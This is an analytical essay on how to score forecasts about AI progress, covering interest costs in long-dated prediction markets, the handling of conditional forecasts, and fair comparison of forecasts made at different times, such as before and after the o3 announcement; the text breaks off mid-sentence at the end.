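Contracts on AI milestones can take years to pay out, and a trader who buys one gives up whatever the money could have earned elsewhere. Suppose a contract pays $1 if it resolves in the buyer's favor in four years, the exchange pays no interest, and a safe investment pays 4% a year. A dollar in the safe investment would grow to 1.04⁴ = $1.17, so a trader who is certain of "yes" does better with the contract only if it costs less than 1/1.17, or about $0.855. The same limit applies to a trader who buys "no", so even if everyone knew that the event wouldn't happen, nobody would have a financial reason to push the price of "yes" below about $0.145.

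*Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (Page and Clemen, 2013) extended this reasoning to traders who aren't certain. If money elsewhere grows by a factor b, a trader with belief q buys "yes" only if q is above pb, buys "no" only if q is below 1 − (1 − p)b, and otherwise stays out. The gap between these limits is b − 1 at any price, or 17 percentage points in the example.

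| Price of "yes" | Beliefs that give no reason to trade |
|---|---|
| 14.5 cents | 0% to 17% |
| 30 cents | 18% to 35% |
| 50 cents | 42% to 58% |
| 70 cents | 65% to 82% |
| 85.5 cents | 83% to 100% |

So a price of 15 cents on a four-year contract may be weak evidence of whether traders think the chance is 15% or 1%. If the event doesn't happen, a 15% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.02 and a 1% forecast gets 0.0001. The limits narrow quickly as contracts get longer, from about 4 and 96 cents for a one-year contract to about 32 and 68 cents for a ten-year one.

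This model assumes that traders hold their contracts until resolution, but they can sell early, so someone who expects the price to move next month has to wait only a month. Page and Clemen also found prices outside the model's limits in data from Intrade, an earlier exchange, and suggest that some traders enjoyed gambling or wanted to influence others' opinions. Still, the prices were biased in the expected direction. Events priced at 20 cents happened 15.3% of the time and those priced at 80 cents happened 87.4% of the time, and the bias was stronger more than 100 days before resolution.

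Contracts on AGI are also asymmetric because "yes" can pay out as soon as AGI arrives, whereas "no" can't pay out until the deadline. A trader who expects AGI next year gives up one year's interest, while a skeptic may give up four years' interest. This lost interest should push prices up more often than down, making traders seem to expect AGI sooner than they do.

*When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) measured how much waiting for a payout lowers prices on Polymarket. Its clearest example is a contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025, where "no" traded at about 96 cents for months. Traders presumably thought the chance of his return was lower than the 4% this price implies, but buying "no" would earn them about 4.2% and tie up their money for most of a year. The paper treats a price as a probability multiplied by a discount for delay, and estimates the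 discount from contracts that stayed close to certain. Near-certain contracts looked less certain when they were further from resolution, and removing the discount eliminated 48–88% of this effect.

Dividing both prices by 0.96 gives 100% for "no" and 4.2% for "yes", which add up to more than 100%. A scorer should instead correct only the near-certain side and subtract the result from 100% to get the other. Some of the estimated discount may be real doubt about the outcome, so the correction can be too large.

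Exchanges can reduce the problem by paying interest. Kalshi began paying 4.05% on both cash and open positions on October 10, 2024. As of December 2026, it pays 3.50%, but only to US users with an average balance of at least $250. Forecast contracts at Interactive Brokers paid 3.13% in July 2026. Polymarket pays 4%, but only on eligible events. In March 2026 there were 13 of these, all about politics or geopolitics, so traders holding long-dated AI contracts there still bore the full cost of waiting.

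If Kalshi kept its current rate for four years, the limits in the worked example would widen from 14.5 and 85.5 cents to roughly 2 and 98 cents. But interest doesn't fully compensate every trader. Maresca (2026) points out in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* that some traders would otherwise buy stocks, which they may expect to return more than 4%. And because the exchanges pay interest on a position's current value, a trader who buys $500 of contracts and sees the price halve earns interest on only $250.

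Too few long contracts have resolved since these payments began for a direct test of their effect, so Maresca ran simulated markets with language models as traders. Lengthening the horizon from four days to two years moved prices about 0.7 percentage points away from the true probability, far less than the 4.7 to 10.9 points that Page and Clemen had found. Paying interest removed about 83% of this loss of accuracy. The small effect of the longer horizon is encouraging, but language models may behave more like textbook investors than people do.

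Traders on Manifold can't put their play money in a savings account, but a bet on 2040 still ties up funds that they could use for other bets on the site. They may also trade mainly for fun. Wolfers and Zitzewitz describe a market in which everyone shares roughly the same belief and wants the excitement of betting at the lowest cost. The price then equals the shared belief, so weak financial incentives don't by themselves make a price meaningless.

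### Turning a series of deadlines into a distribution

Prices for the same event by successive deadlines are points on an arrival distribution, and the difference between two prices is the probability that the event happens between those dates. AI Digest's June 2026 series for AGI gives:

| AGI before | Probability | Added since the previous row | Yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 32% | 32 points | 22% |
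| 2030 | 55% | 23 points | 19% |
| 2031 | 57% | 2 points | 4% |
| 2035 | 72% | 15 points | 10% |
| 2038 | 75% | 3 points | 4% |
| 2039 | 80% | 5 points | 20% |
| 2040 | 78% | −2 points | −10% |

The forecasters probably don't think that AGI is much less likely to arrive in 2030 than in the years just before and after. Small errors in F cause large errors in the hazard. If the figure for 2030 were 50% instead of 55%, the hazard would be 14% in 2030 and in the two years before it. A scorer can use each listed probability for its own deadline, but should fit a smooth curve through the series before calculating the chance for a single year.

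Before repairing the inversion in the last row, the scorer should check that the two questions define AGI in the same way. If they don't, they are about different events and belong in separate series. The scorer should then check the spread, because a two-point inversion may disappear at the prices at which people could trade.

If the contradiction remains, the simplest repair is to average the figures that are out of order, which gives 79% for both deadlines. Statisticians call this isotonic regression. In a longer series, the scorer repeats the averaging until no probability is lower than the one before it, giving more weight to questions with more trading. The repair lowers the total squared error for the two questions no matter when AGI arrives. The improvement is largest if AGI arrives during 2039, when the total falls from 0.69 to 0.67. Because the repair slightly improves the market's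 score, the scorer should offer it to every group that gives forecasts for a series of deadlines.

Traders won't necessarily remove an inversion. If these were real-money prices, someone could buy "yes" for 2040 at 78 cents and "no" for 2039 at 20 cents. The pair would cost 98 cents and pay at least $1 in every case, but possibly not until 2039. A guaranteed profit of 2% over 12 years is too small to make the trade worthwhile.

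### Which day's price to score

A market produces a new forecast whenever its price moves, so the scorer has to decide which one to score. Suppose a question is open for a year and the event happens. The price is 30 cents for the first six months, 60 cents for the next five and 95 cents for the last month.

| What the scorer uses | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Price on the first day | 0.49 |
| Average of the daily scores | 0.31 |
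| Score of the average price | 0.27 |
| Closing price | 0.003 |

Averaging forecasts over days improves a Brier score, as averaging over people does, so a scorer must use the same one of these two averages for every forecaster.

To compare a market with a quote or a survey, the scorer should use the price on the day the other forecast was made. Averaging the midpoints over the preceding day or two keeps one odd trade from deciding the result. This doesn't help if the other forecaster had seen the price before answering. An average over the question's life is better for comparing two markets or websites that were open for the same period, and it measures how quickly each responded to news. These time-weighted scores are hard to compare with a forecast made once.

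The closing price is a poor choice for almost any comparison of forecasting skill. Bürgi and colleagues found that the average error of Kalshi prices fell as closing approached, with a steep drop on the last day. In some markets the outcome is already public by then, and traders are only waiting for the exchange to pay. Late prices can also be poorly calibrated. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026), a study of 23 million trades on Kalshi sports contracts, found that prices matched the frequency of wins in the middle of a contract's life but departed sharply from it near the end.

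### Metaculus's record on AI

Metaculus forecasters enter probabilities directly, so there is no price to interpret and no money to lock up. The scorer still has to choose how to combine the forecasts. Metaculus publishes a time-weighted median, called the Community Prediction. When it reviewed its record on AI questions, it also scored the Metaculus Prediction, which gives more weight to forecasters with good records and then moves the result away from 50%.

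The review responded to a claim that Metaculus's yes-or-no forecasts about AI were "near chance". That claim relied on a Brier score of 0.237, only 5% better than always answering 50%. Metaculus replied that this score came from a small subset of its questions. On all 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI, the Community Prediction scored 0.207, 17% better than always answering 50%. A separate analysis agreed with this score. Metaculus also scored 88 questions with numerical answers, using the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) with each question's range rescaled from 0 to 1. All these scores are averages over each question's lifetime.

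| | 64 yes-or-no questions (Brier) | 88 numerical questions (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Baseline | 0.25 | 0.172 |

It is unfair to call a score of 0.207 "near chance". A perfectly calibrated forecaster expects a score of p(1 − p) on an event with probability p, which is worse than 0.207 when p is between about 30% and 70%. When Metaculus simulated outcomes assuming its average community forecasts were exactly right, the score was worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. But these results show only that the score is compatible with good forecasting. The 50% baseline may also have been easy to beat. If 30% of the questions had resolved "yes", answering 30% to every question would have scored 0.21.

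Metaculus concluded that its forecasters did better on numerical questions than on yes-or-no ones. The raw scores can't establish this, because many of the thresholds that the CRPS covers are far from any plausible answer and therefore easy. That is why the baseline for numerical questions, which spreads probability evenly over the range, scores 0.172 rather than 0.25. The Community Prediction beat the baseline by 44% on numerical questions and by 17% on yes-or-no questions. This supports Metaculus's conclusion, but the size of the difference depends partly on how wide a range the question writers chose.

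The better way of combining forecasts also depended on the type of question. The Metaculus Prediction scored better on yes-or-no questions, while the Community Prediction scored slightly better on numerical ones. Discussing the results, a Metaculus staff member explained that the community had been overconfident on the numerical questions where it did worst, and that moving its forecasts further towards the extremes made this worse. The log score penalizes such errors more heavily than the CRPS does, so the Community Prediction's advantage was clearer under the log score.

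## Scoring conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event assuming that another, the condition, occurs. An example is "If investment keeps growing, there is an 80% chance of the milestone by the end of 2027." If investment does keep growing, a scorer can treat the 80% like any other forecast. If it doesn't, the scorer has to decide whether to drop the forecast, score the condition as well, or work out an unconditional probability that the forecaster didn't give.

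### Calling the bet off

The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti treated a conditional probability as the fair price of a bet that both sides call off if the condition fails. At 80%, the forecaster pays 80 cents for a contract worth $1 if the milestone arrives, and gets the money back if investment stops growing. According to Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, de Finetti worried that people would adjust their price to what they thought the other bettor believed. He therefore proposed a version with no opponent:

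loss = c × (p − o)²

Here p is the conditional probability, o is the outcome, and c is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it fails. A forecaster who thinks the condition has a chance b, and who believes the conditional probability is q, expects a loss of

b × [(p − q)² + q(1 − q)]

Since b multiplies every term, reporting p = q is best however unlikely the condition is. The same argument works for any proper scoring rule. The argument assumes that the forecaster can't influence the condition, but company heads sometimes can.

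Metaculus scores a conditional forecast only if its condition is met. Its *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) uses the example of whether the market value of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would fall below $1 trillion. Forecasters put the probability at 56% if Microsoft's search engine, Bing, reached a 5% market share, and 44% if it didn't. If Bing doesn't reach 5% and Alphabet's value falls below $1 trillion, the 44% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.31 and the 56% forecast isn't scored.

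A scorer should average only over forecasts whose condition held. If voided forecasts counted as zeros, someone who attached a condition with a 10% chance of holding to every forecast, and always said 50%, would average about 0.025.

### Scoring the condition as well

Voiding also discards the forecaster's beliefs about the condition. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) calls it "unlikely" that AI will do month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028, and also unlikely that full automation of AI research would follow in time even if it did. If AI can't do the month-long tasks by then, a scorer who voids the forecast gives no credit for the correct judgment that this was unlikely.

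Joint scoring avoids this. If the forecaster gives the condition a probability b and the consequence a probability p given the condition, there are three possible results:

| Result | Probability | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Condition fails | 1 − b | ln(1 − b) |
| Condition holds, consequence happens | b × p | ln(b) + ln(p) |
| Condition holds, consequence doesn't happen | b × (1 − p) | ln(b) + ln(1 − p) |

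The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the log score of the joint forecast is the score for the condition plus, if the condition held, the score for the consequence. With b = 60% and p = 80%, a forecaster gets −0.51 − 0.22 = −0.73 if both happen. The Brier score of a joint forecast can't be divided this way, but a scorer can still add separate Brier scores for the two parts, and the total is proper.

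Joint scoring needs a probability for the condition, and most people who make conditional forecasts don't give one. It also rewards predicting the condition, which takes a different skill from predicting what would follow from it. An engineer who understands AI but not capital markets could score worse than an economist because of the condition alone, so a scorer should publish separate scores for the two parts.

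### Converting to an unconditional probability

The unconditional probability of the milestone depends on what happens in both cases:

P(milestone) = b × p + (1 − b) × r

where r is the chance of the milestone if the condition fails. For the investment forecast, with a 60% chance that investment keeps growing, this is 0.48 + 0.4r. The forecaster never stated r, so the answer could be anywhere from 48% (if the milestone is impossible without the investment) to 88% (if it is certain). The width of the range is simply the chance that the condition fails. If investment had a 95% chance of growing, the range would be 76% to 81%, and the missing number would hardly matter.

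Less investment shouldn't make an AI milestone more likely, so r is presumably no higher than 80%, which narrows the range for the unconditional probability to between 48% and 80%. Questions that ask about both branches give a narrower range still. For example, the Alphabet forecasts imply an unconditional probability between 44% and 56%, however likely Bing was to succeed.

The treatments give very different scores to the same forecast:

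| Investment | Milestone | Voided if condition fails (Brier) | Joint (log) | Unconditional 48% (Brier) | Unconditional 88% (Brier) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing | Arrives | 0.04 | −0.73 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| Keeps growing | Doesn't arrive | 0.64 | −2.12 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| Stops growing | Arrives | None | −0.92 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| Stops growing | Doesn't arrive | None | −0.92 | 0.23 | 0.77 |

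Voiding is the best default for a forecast with a stated condition, because the scorer doesn't have to make up b or r. If the other group gave only unconditional forecasts, the scorer has to convert the conditional ones and should run the comparison at both ends of the range.

### Conditions in AI forecasts

The 2016 survey of AI researchers attached a condition to its main question. As AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* records, respondents estimating when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist had to "assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The questions about occupations didn't include this instruction. (The word "feasible" in the narrow-task questions works as a condition of its own, that a lab chooses to try.)

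The missing instruction explains little, at most, of why respondents expected the automation of all occupations so much later than HLMI. The chance they gave for occupations should be at least the chance they gave for HLMI times the chance that science continues undisturbed. To get from the median of 10% for HLMI within 20 years down to the 0.01% for occupations, respondents would have had to put the chance of undisturbed science at 0.1% or less.

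The survey also asked how likely it was that machines vastly better than humans at all professions would exist within two years of HLMI, assuming that HLMI exists at some point. That condition has no deadline, so it can never be judged to have failed, and a scorer has to leave these forecasts open while it remains unmet.

Forecasts conditional on "if trends continue" are harder to score, because they are often just arithmetic. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario. If that continued, it said, the takeoff from full coding automation to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The scenario came out in April 2025 and covers the two and three-quarter years to the end of 2027. Dividing by 0.65 gives about 4.2 years, which ends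 in mid-2029. Scoring the dates on the condition that the pace held would therefore mostly test the division. The real forecast is whether the pace will hold, and Lifland and Kokotajlo expected it to slow, at least before counting AI's own contribution to research. By July, their preliminary estimate of the pace was 75%. The condition needs a range, because a scorer who required exactly 65% would void the forecast.

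A trend can also fail by speeding up. Someone who said "if the trend continues, AI will do X by 2028" presumably meant "if progress is at least this fast", so a scorer shouldn't void the forecast because progress was faster. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, discusses a possible case, METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task (measured by how long a human expert would take) that an AI system completes about half the time. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. By early March, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, up from about five for a model released two and a half months earlier. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes the roughly 6.5 hours that the old trend would have given, so the measurement was too imprecise to show whether the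 trend had broken.

The AI Futures Project makes its forecasts conditional on policy. In August 2026, it announced that they would assume development as fast as is technically feasible, arguing that this was more informative than trying to allow for the likelihood of various levels of slowdown. In November, Lifland and colleagues worded the condition differently when they forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". A Superhuman AI Researcher is an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than rely on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The two conditions are not equivalent, because a funding drought would make development slower than is technically feasible without being a deliberate slowdown.

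Forecasts that assume no slowdown set an upper limit on the unconditional probability, because a slowdown shouldn't bring a milestone forward. In August, Kokotajlo forecast a 50% chance of the Automated Coder by November 2027, assuming no slowdown. If the chance of no slowdown was 60%, the unconditional probability is between 30% and 50%.

### Partly met conditions

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development on September 12, 2026. An endorsement alone doesn't slow development, but in late November Anthropic put off pre-training its next model until at least January because of safety and security concerns, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). If the August condition is read literally, it has now failed, which voids Kokotajlo's Automated Coder forecast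 a year before its deadline. Under the November wording, the result depends on whether a delay of this length at one company is "substantial".

The scorer needs a rule specifying who has to slow down, by how much and before what date. For example, the condition could fail if government orders or announced company decisions delay the leading company's next model by more than three months in total before the deadline. Three months is arbitrary, but stating a threshold in advance is much better than relying on an impression formed later.

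For cases near the threshold, the scorer can report the result under both rulings or give the forecast half weight, so that a miss at 80% adds 0.32 to the total loss and counts as half a question. The scorer could also move the deadline back by the length of the delay, but that requires an estimate of how much time was lost, and a company that postpones one training run may use the wait productively.

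Scorers should settle all this before anyone checks the outcomes. A sympathetic scorer who waits until the deadline will see Anthropic's delay as trivial if the milestone has arrived, and will count the forecast as a hit. If the milestone hasn't arrived, the same scorer will see the delay as substantial and void the forecast, so the forecaster can never be wrong. Ideally, the person ruling on the condition wouldn't know the outcome, though this is hardly possible for something as conspicuous as AGI.

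### Which forecasts voiding removes

Even with a perfect rule, the forecasts that aren't voided aren't a random sample. Rapid progress may frighten governments and companies into slowing down, in which case the forecasts left to score come disproportionately from worlds where AI was disappointing.

For example, suppose AI is equally likely to be on a fast path or a slow one. With no deliberate slowdown, the milestone has an 80% chance on the fast path and a 20% chance on the slow one, so a forecaster asked what would happen if nobody intervened should answer 50%. But suppose a slowdown has a 70% chance on the fast path and a 10% chance on the slow one. Three quarters of the cases without a slowdown are on the slow path, and the milestone arrives in only 35% of the cases without a slowdown. In those cases, an answer of 50% has an expected Brier score of 0.25, while an answer of 35% has an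 expected score of 0.23.

Both answers are correct, but they answer different questions. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) distinguishes observationally proper scores, which reward being right about the cases where the condition came about, from counterfactually proper scores, which reward being right about what would happen if someone brought it about. Voiding gives an observationally proper score. The AI Futures Project seems to be answering the counterfactual question, so voiding is less fair to its forecasts the more likely its warnings are to provoke a response.

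Voiding a conditional forecast when its condition isn't met can also mean that forecasters with the same beliefs are scored differently. Suppose two forecasters both see a 60% chance of no slowdown, a 50% chance of the milestone if there is no slowdown, and no chance of it if there is one. One reports the conditional probability of 50%, and the other reports the unconditional probability of 30%.

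| Questions counted | Conditional forecaster's expected score | Unconditional forecaster's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Only those without a slowdown | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Everything each forecast covers | 0.25 | 0.21 |

Neither row compares the forecasts fairly. The scorer first has to convert one forecast into the other's form, using the same probability of a slowdown for everyone.

### Conditions claimed after the fact

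Almost every forecast has unstated conditions, such as the absence of a nuclear war, and a forecaster can easily excuse a miss by citing one afterwards. Suppose someone makes ten forecasts at 80% and five come true, for a Brier score of 0.34. If they drop three of the five misses because of a new regulation, a chip shortage and a recession, their score falls to 0.21, which is better than the 0.25 they would get by always saying 50%.

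The simplest defense is to score every forecast as unconditional. Regulation and recessions are part of the future, so forecasters should allow for them. Readers mostly take forecasts as unconditional anyway. The November update's title, *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*, mentions no condition, and neither does Tadepalli's one-line restatement of the forecast. Scoring this way also keeps every forecast in the comparison, so nobody gains by attaching conditions that are likely to fail.

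One objection to scoring a conditional forecast as if it were unconditional is that this makes technical experts answer for politics, which they may know nothing about. A conditional forecast lets readers supply their own probability of a slowdown. Scoring it unconditionally would also penalize warnings that work. Lifland and colleagues urge the industry to pause or substantially slow frontier development. If companies do so and the Superhuman AI Researcher doesn't arrive in 2027, it would be perverse to count that against the forecast.

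The reply is convincing for conditions that the forecaster stated at the time, even if the headline omitted them. It doesn't help with conditions that appear later, because readers couldn't allow for them. The AI Futures Project's forecasts from before August 2026 are a borderline case, because the authors hadn't agreed on a condition. A scorer should go by what readers could see in the supplementary materials and treat those forecasts as unconditional. The scorer will need a copy of the materials from the issue date, because the group has since edited them to match the new condition.

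## Comparing forecasts made with different information

Converting every forecast into a probability doesn't remove the advantage of answering late. Suppose a forthcoming report will put the chance of a milestone at either 80% or 20%, and nobody can tell in advance which. A careful forecaster who answers before the report comes out says 50% and expects a Brier score of 0.25. One who waits and repeats the report's figure expects 0.16. Even a careless reader who exaggerates the figure to 99% or 1% expects 0.20, which beats the careful early forecaster.

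Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The role of the information set for forecasting*, proved that under any strictly proper scoring rule, forecasters who make ideal use of what they know expect a better score when they know more, unless the extra information leaves their forecast unchanged. A score therefore reflects both what forecasters knew and how well they used it.

A government that needs a forecast today may only care which one is more accurate, whatever the reason. For that purpose, the scorer compares the forecasts as they stood on the same day and doesn't adjust for differences in information. Someone choosing whom to consult next year, when everyone may have read the same reports, needs to know who judged better given what they could know. The scorer then has to compare forecasts made with similar information, or measure each forecast against what was known when it was made.

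### The o3 announcement

The information available to forecasters can change quickly, even during a single survey. AI Digest's survey about AI progress in 2025 was open from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025 and had 421 respondents (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). On December 20, OpenAI announced its o3 model, along with much higher scores on two of the survey's benchmarks.

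Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analyzed the results. Most respondents had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Some also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome.

| Question about the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Share of 80% ranges containing the outcome |
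|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in Python software) | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
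| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

The FrontierMath median was almost exactly right, but it combines two groups that were wrong in opposite directions. Epoch AI puts the median before o3's announcement "around 30% below" the outcome and the median afterward about 10% too high. These must be percentage points, because Binksmith and colleagues report that o3's score of 24% had already exceeded the earlier median. So people who answered before the announcement expected roughly 11%, and those who answered after it expected roughly 51%. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, written a few weeks after the announcement, reports that even the benchmark's main developer was shocked by o3's score and expected the model to win an easy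 gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

The ranges in the last column provide evidence about respondents' judgment that the medians don't. People with little information can still judge well by giving a wide range, and ideally 80% of the ranges contain the outcome, however much the respondents know. The average here is 77%, which is respectable. But only about a third of respondents gave ranges, and all the ranges for a question depend on the same outcome, so the evidence is closer to seven observations than to several hundred.

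Forecasters also answered four more questions about whether OpenAI would report a higher level of risk from its models. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity and 65% for autonomy, and both levels rose. The question about persuasion never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category. Epoch AI counts the fourth question, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, as a "yes", to which the median forecaster had given a 30% probability. The average Brier score for the three resolved questions is then 0.26. In May 2025, however, Binksmith and colleagues expected to rule the fourth question ambiguous because OpenAI had changed its definitions. Without that question, the average is 0.14.

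Epoch AI also compared people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with those who expected it later. On the five benchmarks, the people with longer timelines scored slightly better, with a mean of +0.059 against −0.014, on a leaderboard where scores ranged from about −6 to 2. The p-value was 0.39, meaning that if the two groups were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 39% of the time. The result therefore doesn't show a difference between the groups, but it doesn't rule one out. The comparison doesn't separate answers given before and after o3 was announced. The announcement may have shortened some people's timelines, in which case the short-timeline group would contain more people who had seen the new scores.

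### Unreliable starting points

The survey gave respondents a starting value for each question, and several of these were out of date or measured differently from the outcome. The $4.7 billion revenue baseline used OpenAI's figure for August 2024, and Epoch AI later put the total for the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the survey's baseline. If respondents had applied the same multiple to $6.4 billion, the median would have been $21.8 billion, so on that assumption the old baseline accounts for about 40% of the $14.4 billion shortfall. The rest came from underestimating growth, since revenue reached 4.8 times the end-of-2024 total within a year. The survey also gave respondents more recent information, OpenAI's projection that OpenAI alone would earn $11.6 billion in 2025.

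The organizers told respondents that the best score on Cybench was 35%, not knowing that the US AI Safety Institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The respondents' median forecast was 62%, which was 27 points above the score they were given and 20 points too low. If they had added the same 27 points to 45%, their median would have been 72%, halving the error. We can't know that they would have done so, but it would be unfair to attribute the whole error to bad judgment.

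OpenAI measured o3's score on FrontierMath at about 24%, but the outcome comes from Epoch AI's tests, in which o3's best score was 18.7%. OpenAI had also commissioned the benchmark and had access to all but 50 of its problems and solutions. On SWE-bench Verified, o3's 71.7% was the best of five attempts, but the survey accepted only single attempts. The best single-attempt score at the end of December was 62%. The OSWorld tasks changed during the year, and the RE-Bench outcome covers only five of the original seven problems.

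A scorer should record who measured each starting value, when, and by what method. If the method changed, part of the apparent progress (or lack of it) may be due to the change.

### Comparing forecasts from the same window

The simplest remedy is to compare only people who answered between the same two pieces of major news. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* ranks Thomas Larsen 16th of 413 in the survey and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st, but Larsen answered after o3 and Kokotajlo before it. Larsen was 14th of the 275 later forecasters (top 5%) and Kokotajlo was 8th of the 138 earlier ones (top 6%), so the gap between them almost disappears when each is compared only with people who answered in the same window.

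The same ranks imply that 33 of the top 41 forecasters answered after o3 was announced. Those 33 were 12% of the later group, while the other 8 were 6% of the earlier group. Answering late helped, but Ajeya Cotra came third with forecasts she registered a week before the announcement.

Matching by date discards a lot of data. With a third of the forecasters, the uncertainty in an average is about 1.7 times as large as in the full survey. Dividing the 138 early forecasters by their timelines might leave about 70 in each group, which would make an already inconclusive comparison even less conclusive. Sometimes no matched forecasts exist. For example, the human scores on ForecastBench, a benchmark for language models' forecasting, date from 2024, and many of the models are much newer.

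Each window of forecasts should end when important news arrives, even if that makes it only three weeks long. A calendar quarter that includes the o3 news would mix forecasts made before and after it. The scorer also has to choose the dividing events before looking at the scores, since almost any month of AI news offers several candidates. People who answer early may differ from people who answer late in ways unrelated to the news, so the difference between windows can't be attributed to information alone.

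Matching forecasts by date means the forecasters could have read the same information, though some may not have. This is usually fair, because keeping up with the news is part of a forecaster's job, but it is unfair if the organizers supplied old figures. Epoch AI found respondents reasoning from an old score of 55% on SWE-bench Verified, probably because the survey's reference numbers were updated several weeks after it opened.

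### Carrying forecasts forward

Another approach is to pick a comparison date and use each person's most recent forecast as of that date. This suits judging whose forecast was closer, and it includes people who answered at different times. It assumes that anyone who hasn't published a new forecast still believes the old one.

In AI, that assumption can fail within weeks. On her blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gave a median forecast in January 2026 of 24 hours for the longest METR time horizon reported by the end of the year. According to the blog's *hurtling through 2026* (2026), the forecast already seemed clearly too conservative by early March. A scorer who still treated it as her forecast in the summer would be judging her on a view she had publicly abandoned.

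Carrying forecasts forward also favors forecasters who publish often. Market prices can change within minutes of a new model's release, while a company head may not mention a date again until the next interview. The scorer can make forecasts expire after three months, or whenever something as important as o3 comes out, but this excludes people who forecast infrequently and makes the sample small again. Carrying forward is a poor way to compare judgment because it compares forecasts based on old information with forecasts based on new information.

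### Reference forecasts from the issue date

A reference forecast is a simple forecast against which others are measured. If the scorer builds one for each issue date, using only data available then, forecasts from different dates can stay in the comparison. For benchmark scores, the simplest reference is "no change":

improvement = 1 − (forecast's error / reference forecast's error)

The results depend heavily on the starting value:

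| Median forecast | Starting value | Error of "no change" | Error of the median | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, before o3 | 2% | 38.7 points | About 30 points | 22% |
| FrontierMath, after o3 | 24% (OpenAI's test) | 16.7 points | About 10 points | 40% |
| FrontierMath, after o3 | 18.7% (Epoch AI's test) | 22.0 points | About 10 points | 55% |
| SWE-bench Verified, everyone | 55% | 25.9 points | 7.1 points | 73% |
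| SWE-bench Verified, everyone | 62% | 18.9 points | 7.1 points | 62% |
| SWE-bench Verified, everyone | 71.7% | 9.2 points | 7.1 points | 23% |

On FrontierMath, the later forecasters did better even after allowing for their newer starting point. That isn't enough to show that they had better judgment, because it is one benchmark in one year, and the earlier group had no trend from which to predict o3's jump. On SWE-bench Verified, the same median forecast can be barely better or far better than a forecast of "no change".

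Epoch AI's 18.7% is on the same scale as the outcome, but nobody had that figure in January 2025, so a reference forecast that used it would hold forecasters to information they lacked. The 24% is therefore the right starting value for a test of judgment, and the 18.7% is useful for checking how much the change of evaluator matters. Revised data cause the same problem. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) mentions that Enron drastically revised its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and that many databases no longer show the original figures.

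For yes-or-no questions, a better reference is often what a crowd thought at the time. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, use the score

s = (c − o)² − (p − o)²

where c is the crowd's probability, p is the forecaster's and o is the outcome. A positive score means that the forecaster beat the crowd. Someone who says 50% when the market is at 30% scores +0.24 if the event happens and −0.16 if it doesn't. Someone who copies the market always scores zero, so reading public news that traders have already absorbed earns nothing. Paleka and colleagues also recommend measuring a forecaster's edge over the crowd.

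This method keeps every forecast that has a crowd price, but many AI milestones have no market, or one with little trading. It also assumes the crowd used public information equally well on every date. If traders were slow to react to o3, anyone who answered the next day would get an easy advantage.

### Testing whether a forecast adds anything

Two groups can have the same score and still know different things. Suppose a milestone has a 50% chance of being reached, and each of two analysts has evidence that indicates the correct outcome 80% of the time. Each forecasts 80% or 20%, depending on the evidence, and expects a Brier score of 0.16. If both have read the same report, combining their forecasts doesn't improve the score. If their evidence is independent, someone who combines it correctly will forecast 94% or 6% when they agree and 50% when they don't, which lowers the expected score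 to 0.12.

A forecast encompasses another if it already contains all the useful information in it, a concept that *Forecasting* (2020), a large review of the field, compares with tests of equal accuracy. *At-Risk Transformation for U.S. Recession Prediction* (2026) applies a version for probabilities, which fits the outcomes to both forecasts at once:

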